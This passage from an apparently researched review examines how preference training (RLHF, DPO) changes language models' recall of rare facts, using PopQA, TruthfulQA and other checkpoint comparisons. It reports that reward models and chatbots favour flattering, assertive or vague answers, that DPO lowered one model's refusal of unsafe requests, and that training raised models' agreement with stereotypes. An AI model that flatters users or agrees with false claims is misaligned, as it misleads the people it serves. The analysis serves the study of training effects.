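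If preference training only sharpens the model's answer distribution, top-answer accuracy should stay the same, and coverage should fall on questions where the model's top answer was already wrong. A fall in top-answer accuracy would mean that raters had rewarded falsehoods or that training had done some other damage.

The three-answer example doesn't show two exceptions to the prediction. One is that the formula applies to whole strings of text, and people can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model spreads the truth over six wordings with a probability of 0.1 each, and a popular falsehood over two stock phrases with 0.2 each. The truth starts with 60% of the total. Cubing and rescaling the probabilities leaves it with 27% and the falsehood with 73%. The most likely single string was already false, but now the most frequent answer is false too. A misconception that people repeat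 in fixed phrases could gain in this way.

The other exception arises because the reference model is usually an SFT model, while Zhang and colleagues used a base model to measure familiarity, so the two probabilities don't combine into a single power. Suppose the base model gave the truth a probability of 0.3 and a falsehood 0.6, SFT changed these to 0.5 and 0.4, and both models gave the remaining 0.1 to a third answer. With α ÷ β equal to 2, as in the worked example, preference training would lower the truth to 0.24 and raise the falsehood to 0.76, so raters' taste for familiar text would undo SFT's correction.

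All these calculations assume that training reaches the optimum for every prompt. Real training stops short of that, and its prompts cover very few of the obscure facts a model might know. Any change in the model's answer about Kalai's birthday would come mostly from habits learned on other questions. For instance, the model might become more certain in general or learn to decline questions about private people.

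### Preference collapse without biased raters

A model's answers can become one-sided even if raters don't prefer familiar text. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) assume a reward model that reproduces people's preferences exactly. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, a faithful model would recommend apples 70% of the time. With β set to 1, RLHF multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds, so it achieves this only if the reference model was equally likely to recommend either fruit.

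If the reference model favoured apples 79 to 21, training would turn a 70/30 preference for apples into 90/10 recommendations. If it favoured apples 99 to 1, the recommendations would be 99.6/0.4. As the reference model approaches complete one-sidedness, so do the recommendations, a limit that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. The option that comes to dominate is the one the reference model favoured, even if most people prefer the other. With a reference model that favoured oranges 99 to 1, the trained model would recommend oranges about 98% of the time, despite the same 70/30 preference for apples.

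Smaller values of β make the recommendations more one-sided, even with a balanced reference model. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the raters' 7-to-3 odds to the tenth power. If the reference model recommended both fruits equally often, the trained model would recommend apples 99.98% of the time.

Researchers disagree about which part of RLHF is to blame. Xiao and colleagues point to the reference model, because its biases carry over through the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty only as a counter to it. The formula allows both effects, since a strong penalty preserves any imbalance in the reference model and a weak one amplifies small differences in reward.

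Xiao and colleagues found lopsided reference models in practice. They drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities the reference model gave them. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one. If so, much of the imbalance reflects the answers' length rather than their claims.

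If 70% of raters recognise the right answer to a factual question, users are better off with a model that gives it every time than with one that reproduces the raters' split. Preference collapse does harm when the answer most raters prefer is wrong, as it might be on a medical question that only a few specialists among the raters could answer. The specialists' votes would have almost no effect on the finished model.

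### What DPO can do to other answers

DPO rearranges the same formula so that an answer's reward equals β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. It uses this expression in place of a reward model's score, and trains the language model to give the preferred answer a higher value than the rejected one. In theory, with enough data, DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF, so a typicality bias in the preference pairs would sharpen its results in the same way.

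However, training can lower the probability of both answers and still widen the gap between them, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that the raters never compared.

When preference training makes a rejected answer less likely, the probability it loses can go to whatever was already most likely. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step that pushes one token down raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's existing probability, so the most likely of them gains most, which researchers call the squeezing effect.

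If each of the three answers in the worked example is a single token, and training pushes down only the wrong answer that started at 0.1, one fairly large step raises the common falsehood from 0.6 to 0.71 and lowers the rare truth from 0.3 to 0.26. After three steps, the falsehood is at 0.885, the rejected answer is at 0.001, and the truth is at 0.114, less than half its starting probability, even though nobody rejected it.

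DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, and in the simplest case this cancels the squeeze. If both answers are single tokens and every score can move independently, the two pushes have equal and opposite effects on all the other tokens' scores. Training on a pair of wrong dates would then leave the ratio between the true date's probability and that of any other unmentioned date unchanged. The cancellation fails in longer answers because, once the two texts diverge, the upward and downward pushes act on predictions that follow different words, so nothing offsets the squeeze on the rejected side. It also fails in real models because their internal features tie the scores of different tokens together.

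In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer loses probability during training. They trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was one of the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained.

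Razin and colleagues traced this to how the models represent words. A model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so training it to prefer one over the other acts mainly on the difference between their representations, and an unrelated or opposite word can share that difference. The more similar the representations of two answers are, the more probability the preferred answer tends to lose. The effect also appeared in a more realistic setting, when the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs of answers with the most similar representations largely prevented this drop.

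*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as a single effect, caused by pushing down the probability of rejected answers. But squeezing moves probability to the answer that was already most likely, which would not by itself change the top answer unless that answer was the rejected one. Displacement can move probability to an answer with the opposite meaning, and so could replace a correct top answer with a wrong one.

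Factual preference pairs may be especially prone to displacement. Two biographies that differ only in a date are nearly identical as text, and probably also in the model's representation. Training on a rater's correct preference for the true date could therefore make the model less likely to produce that date. This is an extrapolation from Razin and colleagues' experiments, which concerned agreement and refusals. In normal training, each step also averages over many pairs, some of which may counteract the effect.

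### What raters and reward models favour besides truth

Familiarity is one of several qualities that can raise an answer's reward without making it more accurate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five others: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these qualities. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three commercial chatbots with those of people, who judged 100 pairs for each quality.

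The automated raters chose the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. Across all five qualities, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people least about lists, which people also liked, and most about jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The chatbots chose flattering answers in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

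Reward models may have learned some of these habits from slight imbalances in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the four models. When only one of two answers had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones can still predict many choices from such cues, and it may then rely on them more heavily than any rater did.

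The effect on human choices seems to be modest. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on which answer people preferred. Refusals did not strongly distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones either. If that holds for questions about obscure facts, training on human choices would do little to make a model decline more or less often.

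A bias towards a particular style harms accuracy when the truth is hard to express in that style. A reward for bulleted lists will mostly produce more lists, because a model can put a true date in a list as easily as a false one. But an honest answer about an obscure person may have to be short or admit doubt, and a correct answer may have to contradict something the user has assumed.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a study of AI raters, includes assertiveness and concreteness in its list of biases. Assertiveness means favouring confident answers over hedged ones, and it may also be one reason preference-trained models are overconfident (see the section on confidence and refusals). Concreteness means favouring specific details such as numbers. This seems to contradict the preference for vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, but a rater who can't check the facts may be open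 to both. An invented date looks informative and a vague answer contains nothing the rater could catch as wrong, while an honest answer such as "probably the 1920s, but I'm not certain" has neither advantage.

When a rater can't check a claim, familiarity and style determine the reward. None of these experiments tested such claims separately, so the size of the effect on rare facts is unknown. If raters don't know the answer but don't systematically prefer a particular falsehood, their errors should partly cancel over many comparisons, and the main result would be sharpening.

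Questions with popular wrong answers are different, because the raters' errors tend to favour the same answer. Suppose that a model gives the truth about the Great Wall a probability of 0.6 and the myth 0.3. At the optimum, the two become equally likely when the myth's reward is higher by β ln 2. If β is 0.1, that happens when raters choose the myth in about 52% of direct comparisons, so a slim majority of raters who believe the myth could make it the model's top answer.

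## Comparing released checkpoints on rare facts

If preference training mainly makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favored, its top answers about obscure subjects should stay about as accurate as before. Three families of open models, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, allow a direct check because the Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training and tested each one on PopQA, which contains many questions about little-known subjects.

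### PopQA scores after each stage

The Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 families all went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues reported the scores for Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for OLMo 2, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives those for Olmo 3. All scores are percentages of questions answered correctly. Olmo 3 has a Think line, whose models write out their reasoning before answering, and an Instruct line, whose models answer directly.

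| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | −2.3 | +0.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.9 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 23.6 | 23.5 | 23.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.4 | 29.0 | 28.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
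| OLMo 2 32B | 35.4 | 36.4 | 37.5 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | +3.9 | −5.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | +4.2 | −6.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | +4.8 | −3.5 |

DPO changed the PopQA score by one point or less in six of the seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models. The seventh, Tülu 3 70B, lost 2.3 points. If the test used all of PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions, that drop is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. It could still come from chance variation in a single training run, or from the preference data. The 70B model's data left out about 20,000 pairs on following precise instructions that the 8B model's data included, and added about 83,000 pairs built on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The 405B model lost only 0.3 points, so the loss doesn't consistently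 grow with size.

These tests measure top answers well. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, so sharpening alone should leave nearly every answer unchanged. Checkpoints of the same size also got the same chat template and the same number of solved examples (three for Tülu 3 405B and fifteen for the rest). But the tests don't measure coverage. The solved examples also encourage a model to answer, so the tests would probably not show if it had become more inclined to decline.

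Changing the AI judge made almost no difference to PopQA scores. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 sets of answers, then used DPO to train a separate model on each judge's labels. The five trained models scored between 30.1 and 30.4. This is weak evidence about human raters, because all five judges were language models.

The SFT data mattered much more. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.3 on PopQA when Lambert and colleagues trained it on the data from their previous recipe, Tülu 2, and 29.3 when they used the Tülu 3 data. Meta's finished version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 20.2, nine points below the finished Tülu 3 model built on the same base. Someone who looked only at Meta's version could therefore blame post-training in general for a loss that another recipe avoids. However, the stage-by-stage scores begin after SFT, so they don't show whether the SFT models gained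 or lost accuracy relative to their base models.

### Why Olmo 3 looks different

In all four Olmo 3 models, DPO raised the score by about four or five points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it. Repeated tests of the same model typically differed by less than 0.2 points, so these changes are not measurement noise.

Ettinger and colleagues used a different test, which gave no solved examples and sampled each answer with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6) instead of taking the most probable token each time. With sampling, sharpening can raise the score without changing any top answer, because the model gives its top answer more often. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO removed far less variety from the Think line than from the Instruct line, yet PopQA scores rose by about the same amount in both.

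The preference data may provide another explanation. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and each rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model from the same family, instead of asking a judge to compare answers. The larger model is presumably right more often, so the pairs would tend to favour true answers even when no rater could have recognised them. Training the SFT model to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse across the researchers' benchmarks, while training it on the pairs made it better. The overall gain therefore seems to have come from the contrast between good and bad answers rather than from the new text. The researchers did not single out PopQA in this comparison.

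The losses after reinforcement learning are harder to explain. In this stage, the Think models trained on mathematics, code, instructions and general chat. Their rewards came partly from programs that checked answers and partly from a language model acting as judge, so the stage mixed RLVR with preference training. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which Lambert and colleagues and Walsh and colleagues had kept. When they extended the 32B Think model's training from 750 steps to 2,300, its PopQA score fell another point, to 30.9, while its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1. The test allowed the models to decline to answer, and the published scores don't separate refusals from false answers, so some of the lost points may be refusals.

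Olmo 3 Instruct 7B finished 2.4 points below its SFT version, but DPO had raised its score by 4.2 points, so the loss came after DPO. Comparing only the SFT and final checkpoints could wrongly suggest that preference training caused the loss. Comparing model generations can also mislead. On the same test, the finished OLMo 2 7B scored 25.5, more than eleven points above the finished Olmo 3 Instruct 7B. The Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint was already nine points behind OLMo 2, so most of the gap arose before DPO. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's emphasis on science and technology in pretraining slightly weakened its general knowledge.

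The eleven models are not a random sample of possible recipes, because the Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 teams all included PopQA among the tests that guided their choices. The Olmo 3 team, however, evidently accepted a lower PopQA score in return for better reasoning. The results show that developers can apply DPO without much harm to top-answer accuracy on obscure subjects, but they don't show what happens when developers aren't tracking PopQA scores.

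### Nemotron's ten-point drop

One model in Lambert and colleagues' comparison seems to have lost much more accuracy. Nvidia made Nemotron 70B by further preference-training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Nemotron scored 36.4 on PopQA, compared with 46.4 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The difference can't come from the first round of SFT, because both are finished chat models.

But this may be one of the low scores that Lambert and colleagues attribute to repetition or formatting failures, and Nemotron's other results fit that explanation. Its score fell from 93.7 to 84.7 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 88.0 to 79.9 on a test of following precise instructions. On MATH, which contains much harder competition problems, it fell only from 56.4 to 55.0. If the model had become worse at mathematics, its MATH score should have fallen by more.

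Differences in grading could explain the contrast. For GSM8K, the testing software took the last number in the reply as the answer, so a correct solution followed by a remark containing another number would fail. For MATH, the software looked for the answer in three ways. Nemotron's replies had also changed enough to raise its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares chat replies, from 33.4 to 66.1.

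So a change in how Nemotron replies may account for much of its drop on PopQA. It may also get some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Only reading the replies that the software marked wrong could distinguish these two causes.

### Base models against finished models

Researchers have found larger losses by comparing base models directly with finished ones. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry in a competition to extract facts from language models of up to 32 billion parameters, without web search or fine-tuning. The facts included the areas of places, the seating capacities of venues, award winners and the cities where people had died.

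To choose a model, they asked each candidate for 100 areas, such as the area of a lake, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. They used several wordings, drew 8 to 12 samples, and measured top-answer accuracy and coverage.

Khalil and Mourad gave the base models unfinished sentences to complete, such as "The area of X is". They gave the tuned versions the same sentences and, separately, questions in their usual chat format, which let them test whether a loss came from the weights or from the prompt format.

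| Model | Base, completion: top answer | Tuned, chat: top answer | Tuned, completion: top answer | Base: coverage | Tuned: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The two Gemma 3 models lost a lot of accuracy, and prompting them with unfinished sentences again did not help. Most of the 27B model's loss came from correct answers that no longer appeared in any sample. The base version produced the right area at least once for 95 of the 100 places, and it was the most frequent answer for 88. The tuned version produced the right area at least once for 69 places, and it was the most frequent answer for 58 or 59. When the right area appeared at all, the tuned version was only slightly less likely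 than the base version to give it most often.

Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo lost far less. With only 100 questions, a gap of five or eight points could easily be chance, though all four base models did better than their tuned versions. Khalil and Mourad picked each model's best wording using the same 100 questions, so all the scores are probably a little high. They also attribute the tuned models' coverage figures to the chat format in their table but to the unfinished sentences in their text.

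The difference also appeared in the full competition system, which gave a model a few solved examples, sampled 64 to 256 answers for each item and kept only those that recurred often enough. If none did, it returned nothing, which earned full marks when no correct answer existed. Khalil and Mourad ran this system on all four pairs of models, refitting the thresholds for each. Using the tuned weights instead of the base weights lowered the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.085 for each of the two Gemma 3 models and by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, but did not lower it for Gemma 2 27B.

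Khalil and Mourad also built a separate system around the tuned Gemma 3 27B in chat format, with solved examples and a yes-or-no check of each candidate answer. It scored 0.568 overall, compared with 0.684 for the base model in the main system. The gap was widest for areas, at 0.203, and for seating capacities, at 0.156. It was only 0.012 for countries that share a land border, as one would expect if tuning did more harm to facts that few texts mention. But the tuned model scored 0.946 on borders, so the base model could not have scored much higher. Accuracy on numbers may also drop more easily than accuracy on names for reasons unrelated to rarity, and Khalil and Mourad did not sort their subjects by popularity.

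Each comparison covers all of post-training, including the kind of reinforcement learning that lowered PopQA scores in every Olmo 3 model, so none of them isolates the effect of preference training. Separating the stages would require Gemma 3's intermediate checkpoints.

Khalil and Mourad argue that the loss in accuracy depends on the particular tuning run, because Gemma 2 27B lost much less than Gemma 3 27B, which is the same size. That seems likely, but the two models also had different pretraining. Gemma 3's base version gave more of the areas correctly than Gemma 2's, but its tuned version gave fewer. An improvement from pretraining can therefore disappear from a finished model's answers, and anyone who tested only finished models would miss the loss.

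### Which answers change

Tülu 3 8B scored 29.3 on PopQA both before and after DPO. It might still have lost some correct answers, since gaining an equal number of others would leave the average unchanged.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) counted losses and gains separately. They tested nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into about 100 subjects. A question counted as forgotten if the earlier model got it right and the later one got it wrong. They called forgetting moderate if it affected 10–20% of questions, low if below that and high if above.

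Forgetting was low to moderate between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and was highest in culture and general knowledge. Forgetting was lower in larger models. In base models trained to reason at length, it was usually low, but moderate for general knowledge and high for culture. The same training greatly improved performance in mathematics and logic, so the average score across all subjects could rise while knowledge of culture declined.

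Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses can distort the results. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, scoring 70%. If it retakes the test and guesses again, 7.5% of all questions will change from right to wrong, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing by multiplying the share of lucky answers, 10%, by the overall error rate, 30%. This subtracts only 3%, so the other 4.5% would count as forgetting. Under these assumptions, the error never reaches five percentage points on a four-option test. It could account for a good part of the low figures, but not for the highest figures for culture.

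The prompts also differed, since base models were given solved examples, while tuned models were given none and reasoned step by step. Harmon and colleagues found that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, appeared to have forgotten a great deal mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. They also did not separate SFT from reinforcement learning, because the two had similar effects on forgetting. Their results therefore show where post-training as a whole does the most damage, but do not isolate the effect of preference training.

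*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) looks more closely at the answers that change, using a grammar test of 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one word form, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

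For Gemma 4 31B, the base and post-trained versions were both right on 78.2% of the pairs and both wrong on 4.5%. Post-training turned 14.5% from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right. Losses outnumbered gains in all six model families in the study, and Gemma 4's ratio of five to one was the highest. That ratio overstates how one-sided the change was, because the base model was right on more than 92% of the pairs, leaving far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Post-training lost about 16% of the base model's right answers and corrected about 39% of its wrong ones.

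The base model's preference had mostly been weaker on the lost pairs. In the base version of Gemma 4, the grammatical sentence was a median of about 150 times as probable as the other sentence in pairs that were later lost, and about 3,000 times as probable in pairs that were kept. This margin only moderately predicted which pairs were lost. When one lost pair and one kept pair are chosen at random, the lost pair had the smaller margin about 68% of the time, and up to 82% of the time in other model families.

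Scarcity in training text also raised the odds of losing a pair. Chen and Jumelet grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. At an equal margin, the odds were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. In Gemma 4, the loss rate was 37.4% for the dual, a rare grammatical form for exactly two things, and 11.7% for the third person.

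Rare facts might follow the same pattern. If a base model gives the true author of an obscure novel only slightly more probability than a better-known writer, preference training would be more likely to make it answer wrongly than if the gap were large. But the size of the effect could be very different for facts, because a model learns grammar from every sentence in its training data and may learn an isolated fact from only a handful of documents.

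Another weakness of the comparison is that Chen and Jumelet gave base models the bare sentences but gave tuned models the same sentences inside the chat template. Pure sharpening can't reverse a preference between two sentences, so either the weights changed in some other way or the template caused some of the reversals. The developers of these models have not disclosed their training recipes, so the effect of preference training can't be isolated here either.

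### Erased or harder to reach

When a tuned model no longer gives a fact that its base version gave, training may have overwritten the fact, or the model may still hold it but fail to produce it. Khalil and Mourad favour the first explanation, writing that the tuned Gemma 3 27B "forgot facts it learned". Their evidence is that it could not produce them even with the base model's prompt.

Their samples were too few to establish that. An answer with a 5% probability will be missing from twelve samples more than half the time. Tuning could therefore have cut a correct area's probability from 60% to 5% without eliminating it. Elsewhere in the paper, Khalil and Mourad describe the lost facts as extremely rare in the tuned model's output, which fits their evidence better.

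*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared where base and post-trained versions of the same models store facts, and found that the locations barely changed. This suggests that post-training leaves the mechanism for recalling facts in place, which gives some reason to doubt that it erases facts on a large scale. It does not show that each rare fact survives, because a fact could weaken or change while its location stays the same.

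Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, is more direct evidence that a finished model can store facts it almost never produces. Their classifier picked out some true answers that a model had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts, so twelve samples are weak evidence of what a model has stored. But the experiment found no such sign of the true answer on most of the questions that the model always got wrong. The models may never have learned those facts, or post-training may have removed some of them.

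Calderon and colleagues' results are also evidence against widespread erasure of facts, at least in the largest models, which still held nearly all the tested facts after extensive post-training. Gemma 3 27B is much smaller and may have less capacity to keep old facts while it learns new behaviour.

The Olmo 3 scores show how much a model's recall of facts can change while the facts it stores stay much the same. DPO raised the 32B Think model's PopQA score by 3.9 points, which would be roughly 550 more correct answers on the full test. The preference data consisted mainly of chat, mathematics, code, science and general instructions, and the developers had removed prompts that matched their tests. This data seems unlikely to have taught the model hundreds of facts about obscure people and films, so the SFT model probably stored most of those answers already. The five-point fall in the next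 stage of training may likewise mean only that some facts became harder to recall again.

Changing the question can bring back apparently lost knowledge too. When Chen and Jumelet compared the probabilities of the two sentences, weighting each language equally, Gemma 4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76.1% after post-training. When they asked the model directly which sentence was correct, it fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%, so much of the grammar that seemed lost could still be recovered. Khalil and Mourad tried a similar change with facts, putting their questions in chat format, but it made almost no difference for Gemma 3 27B. If the areas are still in that model, they are harder to recover than the grammar was.

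Harmon and colleagues caution that a model may still have the knowledge to answer a question they count as forgotten, even though their test failed to draw it out. They cite Kotha and colleagues (2024), who attributed apparent forgetting to fine-tuned models misidentifying the task in a prompt rather than to lost abilities.

The 26 or so areas that disappeared from Gemma 3 27B's samples would make a good test. A researcher could apply a classifier like Gekhman and colleagues' to the base and tuned versions, or briefly train the tuned version on the areas of other places and see whether the missing ones return. If they did, a better prompt or a little more training might recover them. If they did not, a user would have to use the base model or look the figures up.

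## Questions whose popular answer is wrong

Preference training could especially reduce accuracy on questions where many people believe the same wrong answer, because a slim majority of mistaken raters might be enough to make the model rank that answer first. Tests built from such questions are the most direct way to check whether preference training pushes models toward popular belief.

### How TruthfulQA works

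The best-known test of this kind is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 short questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition, covering 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked one of them, "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the largest version of GPT-3, then a base model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

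To find questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, the researchers tested candidates on it and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. Removing many of the questions that GPT-3 got right makes the test better at detecting improvement than harm.

Larger base models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo model was 17% less truthful than one about sixty times smaller. But when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The larger models had probably learned everything in their training text more thoroughly, including the misconceptions. The researchers therefore expected fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, to improve truthfulness more than increasing size alone would.

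In the original version of the test, a model writes an answer and people judge whether it is true. "No comment" counts as true, so a model that always declined would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The researchers therefore also recorded whether answers were informative. In GPT-3's best result, 58% of its answers were truthful, but only 21% were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the answers from a person with internet access.

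The before-and-after comparisons below mostly use multiple-choice versions. In one, called MC2, the score is the total probability the model gives to the true answers, divided by the total it gives to all the listed answers. In the single-answer version, only one option is correct and the score is ordinary accuracy.

### Gains from DPO

Lambert and colleagues used MC2 to test Tülu 3 after each training stage. DPO raised the 8B model's score from 46.8 to 56.1 and the 70B model's from 55.7 to 67.9. RLVR then lowered those scores by 1.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

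*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of a modified form of DPO, reports scores for two more models. The table also includes scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | TruthfulQA before DPO | TruthfulQA after DPO | MMLU before DPO | MMLU after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 46.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 55.7 | 67.9 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
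| Mistral 7B | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.7 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 51.7 | 56.3 | 65.7 | 66.1 |

TruthfulQA scores rose by more than MMLU scores in all four models, and Mistral's rose while its MMLU score fell, so the gain doesn't simply reflect a general improvement at exams. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained least, perhaps because it was already a finished chat model. Liu and colleagues also tried three alternatives to DPO (KTO, SimPO and their own method, FocalPO), which raised the two models' scores by 3.9 to 12.2 points.

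Part of the gain Liu and colleagues report may come from training on test questions. Both models learned from prompts in the UltraFeedback preference dataset, which originally included TruthfulQA questions. Lambert and colleagues removed those questions before training Tülu 3, but Liu and colleagues don't report doing so, which makes the Tülu 3 scores better evidence.

Sharpening alone probably can't explain these gains. It does affect MC2, because the score depends on the answers' probabilities and not just on which answer ranks first. Suppose a question has one true answer and one false one, and sharpening cubes their probabilities. A true answer that started with 60% of the total would end with 77%, and one that started with 40% would end with 23%. Tülu 3 8B started at an average of 46.8, so sharpening should have lowered its score on many questions while raising it on others. A nine-point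 gain more likely means that some true answers overtook false ones.

This result is plausibly due to the AI judge, GPT-4o, which scored the answers partly on truthfulness and was probably trained on the standard corrections to most popular myths. As with PopQA, using other AI judges made little difference, with TruthfulQA scores between 55.4 and 56.1. Human raters who believe the myths could produce a different result.

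More preference training doesn't always help, either. Nemotron 70B scored 62.6 on MC2, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the model Nvidia built it from, scored 66.8. Badly formatted replies might explain much of Nemotron's drop on PopQA, but they are less likely to explain this one, because MC2 doesn't require extracting an answer from a reply.

### The opposite result in "More RLHF, More Trust?"

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell consistently over two stages of training, with most of the loss coming from the first stage, SFT. They started with the base models Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used SFT to train each one on the preferred answers in Anthropic's HH dataset, a collection of human choices between chatbot replies. They then trained one copy of each SFT model with RLHF and another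 with DPO.

The size of the loss is unclear. The paper reports an average decrease of 25% in its text, but in the caption of the results figure, truthfulness "slightly decreases". Both descriptions could be right if the 25% is a relative change, which is how the paper reports the result of another test, on recognising immoral actions. The average error rate on that test fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after RLHF and 40.3% after DPO, an average drop of about 17.5 points, which the paper reports as a 31% improvement. Similarly, a fall in TruthfulQA accuracy from 32% to 24%, for example, would be a 25% decrease but only eight points.

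Much of the apparent conflict with Tülu 3 comes from different baselines. Li and colleagues measured the loss from the base model, whereas the Tülu 3 scores start after SFT, so Tülu 3 could also have lost accuracy during SFT before gaining it during DPO. Since most of the loss in Li and colleagues' models came from SFT, their result is weaker evidence against preference training than the paper's title suggests.

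The preference data also differed, in that the HH raters chose replies for being helpful and harmless. Li and colleagues point out that general-purpose datasets like this one usually give no explicit weight to truthfulness and similar qualities. Raters could easily prefer a confident reply that repeats a myth. The researchers estimated how much each training example contributed to changes in truthfulness, and found that a few examples accounted for most of SFT's effect in Pythia-6.9B. If that estimate is right, cleaning the data might have prevented much of the loss.

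A change in accuracy may also partly reflect a change in how models this weak pick from a list. Li and colleagues showed each model four or five options, with no solved examples, and asked it to repeat the correct one, so a model could fail by handling the list badly. Before any training, Pythia-1.4B repeated one of the options 91.8% of the time and Llama-7B always did, but the researchers don't give the rates after training. One sample reply in their appendix combines the number of the true option with the text of a false one. Random guessing would get 20–25% of these questions right, and Lin and colleagues had found that earlier base models did no better than chance on their multiple-choice version.

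Another test by Li and colleagues gives a clearer sign of movement toward false beliefs. They asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements of stereotypes about demographic groups. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80% after RLHF or DPO, although SFT again caused most of the increase. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users. That would be a different problem from believing a myth, since the same model might reject a stereotype if a user rejected it first.

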